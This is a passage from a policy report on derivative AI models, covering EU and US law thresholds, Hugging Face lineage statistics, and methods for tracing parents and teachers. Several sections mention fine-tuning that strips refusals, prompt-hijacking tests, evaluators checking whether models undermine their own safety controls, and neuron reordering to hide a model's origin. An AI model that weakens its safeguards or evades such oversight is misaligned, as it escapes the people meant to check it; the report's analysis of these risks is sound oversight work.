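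A developer that signs the Code normally has to let independent outsiders evaluate its model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer can skip this if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, based on benchmark scores and other characteristics such as architecture. The developer also doesn't need to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for such a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

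*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, applies the provision to a family of models. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and uses similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for the two smaller models. This avoids a lot of duplicated work and is probably reasonable for capabilities.

The provision is less useful and somewhat riskier for derivatives made by someone else. Developers usually have the necessary information only about their own models. A company that trained a student model on a rival's answers through an ordinary account doesn't know the teacher's architecture or how its safeguards work, so it would struggle to claim the exemption. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model knows much more, but it can claim the exemption only if the parent model has already been shown to comply.

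Suppose it has. Fine-tuning leaves the architecture alone and may hardly change the benchmark scores, so by these two measures a model that has lost its refusals can look just like its parent. The requirement for similar safeguards should exclude such a model, but only if the company checks that the safeguards still work after training. Assuming they do because the parent had them would defeat the purpose. (Whether the law covers such a company at all is a separate question.)

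### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Some vendors let customers fine-tune a closed model without handing over the weights. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would run customers' training data through its moderation filters. Those filters can catch a customer who uploads thousands of harmful answers.

Screening training data can't catch harmless data that weakens refusals by accident. OpenAI's checks also didn't prevent the emergent misalignment experiments on GPT-4o. The researchers must have used OpenAI's own service, since the company hasn't released that model's weights. To find this kind of damage, a vendor has to test the finished model as well as the data.

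Even an imperfect check at this stage is much better than none. The tuned weights stay on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can keep filtering the model's outputs and can still shut the model down.

### What ends when a customer hosts the weights

According to OpenAI's card, if an account shows signs of misuse after the model's release, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together, the company may add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, or suspend or ban it. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against a single user instead of the whole business. OpenAI's systems also look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal.

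All of this ends when a customer switches to running model weights on its own machines, as Revolut did for its coding work. The customer can build its own monitoring, but it sees only its own traffic. Someone who spreads a harmful project over several companies' chatbots would look harmless to each company, and nobody could ban that person from all of them at once.

Central updates also end, which may matter more to an ordinary business. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker hijacked Haiku 4.5 in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and Haiku 5.5 in fewer than 0.1%. A company that rents Haiku gets this improvement by changing a model name, while one that built its own agent in late 2025 keeps whatever weaknesses its model had until it retrains or replaces the model. If someone finds a serious flaw in an open-weight model, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw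 copies already downloaded.

Most companies can't realistically match the labs' testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 family that work across many requests, while Harvey's entire training run for Tenet took about 219,000. OpenAI counts in hours of the older A100 chip, so the real gap may be smaller. A company with a narrow product needs much less testing, but it can't assume that OpenAI's or Moonshot's testing covers what it built.

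### Who could take over

Cloud hosts are the most obvious candidates. A host that runs an open-weight model as a service handles every request, so it could filter outputs and ban accounts much as OpenAI does. It could also run the activation classifiers that OpenAI uses, although fine-tuning can change a model's activations enough that the classifiers might need retraining for each derivative. A host that only rents out GPUs normally doesn't see the requests. The main risk for a strict host is losing business to others that offer the same model.

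OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to dozens of hosts, could in principle stop a customer banned by one host from moving to the next. Hugging Face, another marketplace, scans uploaded files for malware but doesn't test whether a model still refuses any requests. It can delete a dangerous model's page, but not the copies people have already made.

That leaves the deployers, who have the logs, know what normal use looks like, and can limit what a model is able to do. Intercom's summarizer doesn't need to send email, for example, so Intercom can withhold that ability. But companies tend to test what they are paying for. Intercom's published comparison of summarizers uses measures that suit the product, but a safety evaluator would learn almost nothing from them.

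### Assessors inside the labs

The most ambitious new form of outside testing doesn't help much with derivative models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

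Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will look for, including whether training rewards models for undermining their own safety controls and whether models undermine those controls when OpenAI uses them internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

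NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but considers the four organizations credible and their planned work valuable.

Wider access wouldn't change who is being assessed. These teams can find a flaw in how OpenAI trains its models, which could benefit everyone who rents a model from OpenAI, even a cheap one. But they have no access to Tenet, Revolut's self-hosted models or anything else a customer trains elsewhere.

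### Testing a sample

Nobody can examine every derivative as closely as Apollo will examine OpenAI's models, but an evaluator could test a random sample. If a share r of all derivatives has lost its safeguards, the probability that n random tests find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one derivative in 200 is damaged, 300 tests have about a 78% chance of finding at least one (P = 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes 598 tests. With 300 tests, the chance falls to about 14% if one derivative in 2,000 is damaged.

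These figures hold only if the test always detects a damaged model. If it misses a fifth of damaged models, the 78% falls to 70%. A test that samples a single answer to each request, or uses only one prompt format, could easily miss that many.

Testing a small random sample will also miss most of the damaged models. If one in 200 of 10,000 derivatives is damaged, there are 50 damaged models, and testing 300 at random would find 1.5 of them on average. Sampling is much better for estimating how common the problem is. If all 300 models pass a reliable test, an evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the population is damaged, or up to about 100 models in this example.

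The computing cost is small. Testing 300 models with 320 prompts each, enough to detect a moderate loss of refusals, would require 96,000 answers, most of them cheap to generate. The evaluator could reduce the work further by sampling more heavily from widely used models or from those whose parent models have weak safeguards.

Getting a random sample is harder. An evaluator can download public derivatives from Hugging Face, but private models aren't on any list, and the evaluator would need a company's permission to test one.

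## Population studies: counting derivatives and tracing their parents

Hugging Face is the closest thing to a list of public models that an evaluator could sample from. Anyone can upload a model there and decide how much information to give about it. Several research teams have analyzed this information across the whole site.

### Three million models and their family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent and the kind of change they made: fine-tuning, quantization, an adapter, or a merge, which combines the weights of several models. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. IBM's original has 18 children, 13 of them quantized copies, and only two of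 the 18 have children of their own. Some other trees are almost 40 generations deep.

None of the four labels covers distillation. If a student appears in a tree at all, it appears under the model whose weights it started from. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models would be children of Qwen and Llama, with no link to R1, which generated their training data. Two sizes of Qwen1.5 also appear as unrelated in the trees, because Alibaba uploaded each as a base model. The link can be missing in the same way when a developer distils a small model from its own large one.

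Most uploaders don't name a parent model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models had a parent on record when the site held 1.5 million models. The totals also include many models that aren't language models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

Hugging Face has kept growing. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted more than 2.6 million public models at the end of February 2026, and an undated snapshot of the site's *Models* page shows 3,192,960. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news article on the site's fall report, says software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September.

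Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its summer report, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. 凤凰网 reports that the Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by December. Such counts depend heavily on how a derivative is defined. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found over 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba itself claimed more than 300,000 in August, Fortune (2026) reports, about twice what Hugging Face counted that month.

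Through July, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the random sample of 300 models in the earlier example would equal about a day and a half of uploads for Qwen alone.

### Uploaded, downloaded and used

Most of these models have almost no users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once per model per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Just 2,875 models, chosen because each had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, made up 49.6%. (Hugging Face's spring report attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, which looks like a misreading of this result.)

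Cleaning the download counts matters a great deal because much of the raw traffic comes from automated software that fetches the same file repeatedly, often without using it. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the summer report, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for all models over five years.

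The summer report also says that 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads and that 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads. In the spring, Hugging Face put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. New uploads can't explain the jump, because the share would have risen only to about 59% even if nobody had downloaded any of the half million models added between January and July. The two reports must use different counting methods, though both find that use is extremely concentrated.

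Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of historical downloads where the model's size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Small open-weight models lost share in OpenRouter's data, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because many of the smallest models classify images or compare texts. These models don't generate anything, so they never competed with a frontier model. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model grew only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the mean rose from 827 million to about 20 billion. A minority of users moved to enormous models, and the rest kept using models of roughly the same size.

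For Longpre and colleagues' data, trained annotators also recorded how developers had made each of the 2,875 leading models. Quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, and the share of models made with adapters or similar methods rose from 6.5% to 8.8%. Distillation did not become more common. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have moved to other ways of using a strong model, such as having it generate training data. This report also counts training on a teacher's answers as distillation, so the finding may partly reflect what developers call the method.

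Three groups that repackage other people's models, mostly by converting them into formats that run more efficiently, received over 22% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. Many users therefore run a file that the original developer never tested.

Even a cleaned download count is only a proxy for use. Intercom could download Qwen once and then use its fine-tuned version for millions of customer conversations, while a hobbyist might download 50 models and delete them that evening.

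### What disappears down the tree

Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of parents and children across 320,065 links and found that the license changed in 15% of them (about 48,000). They could rank the 20 most common licenses so that 84% of the changes ran in one direction, broadly from restrictive or commercial terms toward permissive ones. Google's Gemma license, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the license, and forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. When a child of a Gemma model has a different license, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such rules. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms, and a company that downloads the child might reasonably believe it faces no restrictions.

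Newer parent models have fewer license restrictions for their derivatives to lose. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026, 81% came with an Apache 2.0 or MIT license, according to 华尔街见闻. The figure for American models of that size was 29%.

Derivatives also have less documentation than their parents, whose model cards are about twice as long on average. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase like "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, whereas Horwitz and colleagues say in one part of their paper that over 60% have none and in another that over 50% have none. Laufer and colleagues counted cards as short as 11 characters, so a stricter definition by Horwitz and colleagues may explain some of the gap.

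A buyer could learn from a good model card whether another model generated the training data. But Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. One popular derivative of Qwen3.8-27B on Hugging Face's list has "Fable" in its name, which may mean that its maker trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. A name isn't evidence, though, so an investigator would have to test the model.

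### Inferring a missing parent

With both sets of weights, an investigator can compare them directly. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little. Suppose it changes a large weight matrix by 5% of its overall size, in a direction unrelated to the original values. The cosine similarity between parent and child is then

1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999

Two unrelated matrices of the same size have a similarity close to zero, typically about 0.0002 for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier adapter example, so the test should cause very few false alarms. Subtracting one matrix from the other can also show how the child was made. If the difference has a rank of only 32, for instance, the developer probably trained a rank-32 adapter and merged it into the weights.

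High similarity between two models doesn't show which came first. Upload dates help, and Laufer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with larger weights tended to be higher up the family tree. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used two properties of the weights to rebuild a family graph of over 500 models without any records, and also a graph of models in real use. The result is promising, but Hugging Face holds about three million models, and comparing every pair would take 4.5 trillion comparisons. Checking each model only against likely parents would take far fewer.

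Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make the comparison harder by reordering its neurons. Horwitz and colleagues explain that this scrambles the raw weights without affecting the model's answers. An investigator then has to match up the neurons before comparing the weights.

Even then, a student that trained on Claude's answers but started from Qwen's weights just looks like a child of Qwen.

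Comparing outputs can detect a teacher as well as a parent, even when an investigator can only query the model. The investigator picks prompts that unrelated models tend to answer differently, such as asking for the next word of an odd sentence. Suppose unrelated models agree with the suspected parent on 30% of the prompts, and the model under test agrees on 45%. With 400 prompts, an unrelated model would match about 120 times, give or take nine, so 180 matches would be strong evidence that the two models are related. With 20 prompts, the same rates give nine matches against an expected six, which could easily be chance.

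The 30% is hard to choose. Two models trained on the same public dataset will agree unusually often even if neither learned from the other, so the comparison group has to include such models. But nobody outside the companies knows what most models trained on. A product's instructions and filters also change its answers. An outsider trying to identify the model behind Intercom's Apex, for example, could only send prompts through a customer service agent.

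A vendor can also plant evidence in advance by watermarking its model's text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token, and the software slightly raises the scores of one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but tokens from the favored half turn up more than 50% of the time. A student trained on enough of this text may acquire a weak version of the same preference. To test for it, the vendor generates n tokens with the student, counts the number g from the favored half, and calculates

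z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 52% of 10,000 tokens come from the favored half, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. With only 1,000 tokens, the same 52% gives a z of about 1.3, which would happen by chance about once in ten tests. The calculation assumes the tokens are independent, so repeated phrases would make the result look stronger than it is.

This test can't identify a teacher whose vendor didn't watermark its text, and the mark may not survive if a different model rewrites the answers before training. A positive result also doesn't show how the text got into the training data. The student's developer could have bought the answers or collected them from web pages where other customers posted them.

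| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader's tags | Public records | Declared parents | Most models have none |
| Comparing weights | Weights of both models | Parents of fine-tuned, merged or quantized models | Can't detect a teacher |
| Comparing outputs | Answers from both models | Parents and teachers | Shared training data looks like descent |
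| Watermarks | The student's answers and the vendor's key | Teachers with watermarked text | The vendor must act in advance |

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate test can be misleading when true descendants are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of two million models descend from a certain teacher, and that a test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. It finds 9,500 real descendants. It also flags 1% of the remaining 1,990,000 models, or 19,900. The share of alarms that are correct is

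9,500 / (9,500 + 19,900) = 32%

So two out of three accusations would be wrong, although the test is right about 99% of the models it examines.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last 5% of descendants. At the stronger watermark result's rate of one false alarm in 30,000, the test would wrongly flag only about 66 models. Narrowing the search also helps. If public configuration files and upload dates reduce the candidates to 100,000 models without excluding any true descendants, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 900 false alarms, and 91% of all alarms are correct.

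A second test with the same accuracy would leave 9,025 real descendants and 199 false alarms, provided its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two output comparisons probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that shares training data with the teacher would tend to set off false alarms in both. An output comparison followed by a watermark test would work better.

### Catching the copying as it happens

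A vendor can also look for distillation in its own traffic, before a student model exists. The most detailed public account, summarized by Toner, comes from Anthropic. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges on over 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and judged the exchanges to be attempts at distillation. OpenAI and Google have also reported such campaigns, and all three vendors say this use breaks their terms of service.

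Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, fewer than many ordinary business customers have. A vendor that reviews accounts one at a time would therefore miss a campaign like this. To detect it, the vendor has to link thousands of accounts, for instance through similar prompts or payment details.

The numbers don't show how much the three companies gained. Toner thinks it is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI, and unlikely that it is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. An estimate of the total would also have to include undetected campaigns.

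Detection of this kind is almost useless against the small specialized models that cost pressure encourages. Intercom trained its summarizers on 60,000 samples, less than 0.4% of 16 million. A company that already pays to use a frontier model to sort its support tickets can train on the questions and answers in its own logs. It doesn't have to send extra requests, so it looks like a normal customer to the vendor until it stops paying.

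Vendors also can't see students that learn from an open-weight teacher on private machines, or from answers that somebody else collected. They can't see models built on a student, either. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K3, then Harvey's Tenet, which started from Kimi K3, learned from Claude indirectly. Neither Harvey's account with Anthropic nor Tenet's declared parent would reveal this.

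### Derivatives that nobody counts

All these population studies leave out private models. Horwitz and colleagues write that companies and research labs hold many more models than the public sites do, but give no estimate. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reports that half of the Fortune 500 have deployed their own private or open models on Hugging Face. Researchers who collect the site's public records can't see the private models there, or any that companies keep on their own servers.

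The number of private models may matter less than the work they do. Most public derivatives have hardly any users, but a company that spent $60,000 on a model probably intends to use it every day. A random sample from Hugging Face would contain mostly abandoned experiments and quantized copies, and might not include anything like Intercom's summarizer. Private business models could lose their refusals at a much higher or lower rate than public uploads do.

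### Is it enough to watch the parents?

Evaluators could not realistically test three million models, but they could monitor the few from which most of the others descend. Lambert and Brand (2026) describe about 1,500 mainline open models as the foundation of the whole ecosystem, and evaluators could realistically test that many.

Derivatives are concentrated in a few model families, though less than it sounds. Constellation Research's figures imply that Meta's models have about 58,000 derivatives. Adding those of Qwen and Google brings the total to about 292,000, a tenth of all the models on Hugging Face last summer. If the share of models with a named parent was still below 30%, these three sources accounted for at least a third of the recorded family links. Many models with no named parent may belong to the same families. The dependence is clearer among the largest models. According to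 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released from January to July were adapted from Chinese ones.

Testing parent models is most useful for tracking capabilities. Ordinary business training rarely adds dangerous capabilities, so a test of the parent gives a reasonable first estimate for its derivatives. A backdoor or unwanted behavior in a popular parent could also spread to thousands of derivatives, so finding it early would be very valuable. Hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights.

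A model's relatives can also help predict its ordinary performance. Horwitz and colleagues took 17,500 models descended from Mistral 7B, only 300 of which had a truthfulness test score, and estimated each model's score by averaging those of its nearest relatives. They report that this worked surprisingly well. It may be better to test a model's siblings than its parent. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, because developers tend to change the same things. But they compared descriptions of the models, not their behavior.

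The approach fails for refusals. The laboratory student models lost theirs through harmless training, and some uploaders remove them on purpose. The Qwen3.8-27B derivative with "Fable" in its name is also labeled "Uncensored". Hugging Face lists 1.73 million downloads for this derivative and 7.52 million for Alibaba's original.

Popular derivatives therefore need tests of their own, and there are few enough to make this practical. Running 320 prompts on each of the 2,875 models that made up half of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted would take 920,000 answers, and many of those models don't generate text and could be skipped. The tests would have to be quick, because interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring report.

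## Legal texts: which derivatives the rules reach

Any company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could afford to run 320 test prompts on the result. The law determines whether it must do so or take any other precaution to protect the public. The main AI laws mostly assign duties based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is a poor way to identify derivatives.

### The EU's one-third rule

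The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and are built into other companies' products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

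Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it only has to document its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

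Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't come close to a third. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as generating text, because the computer also has to work backward through the network to find out how to adjust each weight. For an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on 1 billion tokens, whose parent learned from 15 trillion:

tuning = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

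a third of the parent's training = ⅓ × 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, about 5,000 times the billion tokens assumed here. Even a billion is a high estimate for a business's model. The ticket sorter's 100,000 examples came to 200 million tokens, so one pass through them is 25,000 times too small to count.

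Many modifiers don't know how much computation the parent took, and the guidelines give them two fallback thresholds. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the parent has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't. An 8-billion-parameter model reaches the lower threshold after about 700 billion tokens of tuning.

Even Harvey's Tenet probably stays under the threshold. Its training took roughly 219,000 GPU-hours. If every GPU had done 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about the peak speed of an H100, the total would be 7.9 × 10²³ operations, a quarter of the higher fallback threshold. That threshold applies if Moonshot trained the parent model, Kimi K3, on more than about 16 trillion tokens, which is likely for a model of its size. The same total would be more than twenty times the lower fallback threshold, so a company whose parent model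 is poorly documented may have to guess which threshold applies.

A more basic weakness is that computation measures the work a modification took, not how much it changed the model's behavior. Guo and colleagues removed most of their models' refusals with 1,500 harmful examples. At 500 tokens per example, one pass through them takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. Meta trained Llama 2 7B, one of the models in that experiment, on 2 trillion tokens, so the harmful part of the tuning used nearly a million times less computation than the one-third threshold.

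Each company also counts only its own changes. In a long chain of derivative models on Hugging Face, every modifier could stay far below the one-third threshold even if the last model behaves nothing like the first.

### Students trained from scratch

A student that starts from random weights isn't a modified version of its teacher, so the one-third rule doesn't apply to it. Its maker is the provider of a new model if the model is general enough and used enough computation in training. The Commission's published answers on the guidelines don't mention distillation, but recital 111 of the AI Act counts "synthetic data generation" toward a model's training computation, which would include the computation used to generate training text with a teacher.

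Counting the computation used to generate training text can decide whether a student exceeds the threshold. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, about half of the 10²³ threshold. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates all of that text, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes another 2 × 10²³. The total is about 2.5 × 10²³, well over the threshold. A company that buys the teacher's answers from a vendor usually doesn't know the teacher's size, so it can only estimate the total. The recital doesn't list the teacher's own training, so a student doesn't become a systemic-risk model merely because its teacher was one.

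A specialized student model may fall outside the rules, because the Commission says that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP may, in exceptional cases, not count as general-purpose if it lacks significant generality. A model that can only sort support tickets would be a good candidate for this exception, however much compute its developer used to train it.

The Commission reads "placing on the market" to include models that a company uses internally if they are essential to a product or service it provides to others, so keeping a model private doesn't by itself exempt it. Intercom's summarizer could fall under this reading, but the one-third rule would almost certainly exempt it. Likewise, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model usually won't need the Code of Practice's exemption for "similarly safe" models, because it isn't the provider of a model.

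### High-risk uses

Another part of the AI Act regulates systems by their use, regardless of how the model inside was trained. The Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, grading students and some police work. Whoever supplies a system for one of these uses has to manage its risks, document it, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy and security. The deployer has to appoint competent people to oversee it.

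A small model that ranks job applicants brings the same duties as a frontier model used for that purpose. A company that adapts a general model for a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. A bank that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to score loan applications would therefore have duties under the rules for high-risk uses, but none under the rules for general-purpose models.

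These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Most of the specialized models in the company reports wouldn't be subject to these duties either, because customer service, coding and contract review for a law firm aren't on the list. The rules on high-risk uses address errors and discrimination in some detail, but they are less suited to finding out whether a customer could get a company's chatbot to help with a crime.

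### The American line at 10²⁶

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York copied the definition almost word for word when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

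Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the duties under the two states' laws. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York or 15 days in California. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

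The fine-tuning in the EU example took 2 million times less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold, and even training its parent model took about 140 times less. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) states that neither law "is scoped to apply to small developers".

The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that fine-tunes a parent already above 10²⁶ might have become a frontier developer, and Cooley advises such companies to check. New York's wording suggests that nearly all of them have not, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* also says that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, aren't frontier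 developers. A derivative could therefore count as a frontier model without anyone having a frontier developer's duties for the changes made by fine-tuning.

California's legislators seem to have expected such a gap. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a finding in the law that models from smaller companies, or ones "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

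### What happened to New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature originally went further. The version it passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, or a model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a computing cost of over $5 million.

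Lawyers disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act still covers distilled models after its amendment. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says it does if their developer has enough revenue. Cooley says the amendment removed them, as does MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Cooley and MultiState are right. The amendment, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S. 8828, repeals and replaces the entire earlier article. The new definition of a frontier model has only the 10²⁶ test, and the definition of knowledge distillation is gone. The codified law in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, checked in November 2026, doesn't mention distillation either. The National Law Review article dates from January 2, six days before a senator introduced the amendment, and describes the expected contents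 of the final law.

The lost clause would have reached few cheap specialized models anyway. It counted the computing cost of the final training run, which for the ticket sorter was about $45, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold. It also required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher, which a narrow specialist arguably doesn't. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Harvey's Tenet would have failed several of these tests, since its training cost roughly $1.1 million in GPU time and relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

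The clause was better suited to the frontier labs' own cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash. A distilled model like these can have hundreds of millions of users, and the original law would have required its developer to have a safety protocol for it even if training the model itself took far less than 10²⁶ operations. Google already publishes model cards for these models, but without the clause, New York requires one only if the model's own training exceeds the compute threshold.

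### The federal drafts

Two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a federal version in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It applies to developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue and sets a higher tier at $500 million. According to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models but not those on using or deploying AI. So a state could still regulate how a bank uses a fine-tuned model. The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

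In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years, would need an independent audit every year. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and a licensed outside organization would also assess whether its safeguards are adequate. A young lab with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in costs would not be in the upper tier of either proposal, but only the FRONTIER Act would classify it as large.

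In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters of the bill argue in part that it lets smaller innovators build new technologies "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape."

Both texts do have one provision that bears on derivatives. They define a "substantial modification" of a frontier model to include releasing its weights or enabling a new way to fine-tune it, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This makes the parent model's developer responsible for the assessment, at the last point when it can still withhold the weights. That seems sensible, because the developer has the staff and computing power to test what others could do with the model. But it can only assess the kinds of fine-tuning it thinks of, and it has no duty to check what customers actually made.

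Neither proposal was close to becoming law in the autumn. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

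In its July report, Mintz (2026) describes Illinois's S.B. 315 as the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models. New York included an audit requirement in its original RAISE Act but dropped it in the amendment.

| Rule | Line for the model | Line for the company | Clause on distilled models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None | None, but generating training text counts | In force |
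| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | 10²⁶ and $100 million in computing | $100 million spent on training frontier models | Yes, above $5 million in computing | Replaced |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | None | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | $50 million and $500 million revenue | None | Discussion draft |
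| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | None | In committee in September 2026 |

### Frontier models below the line

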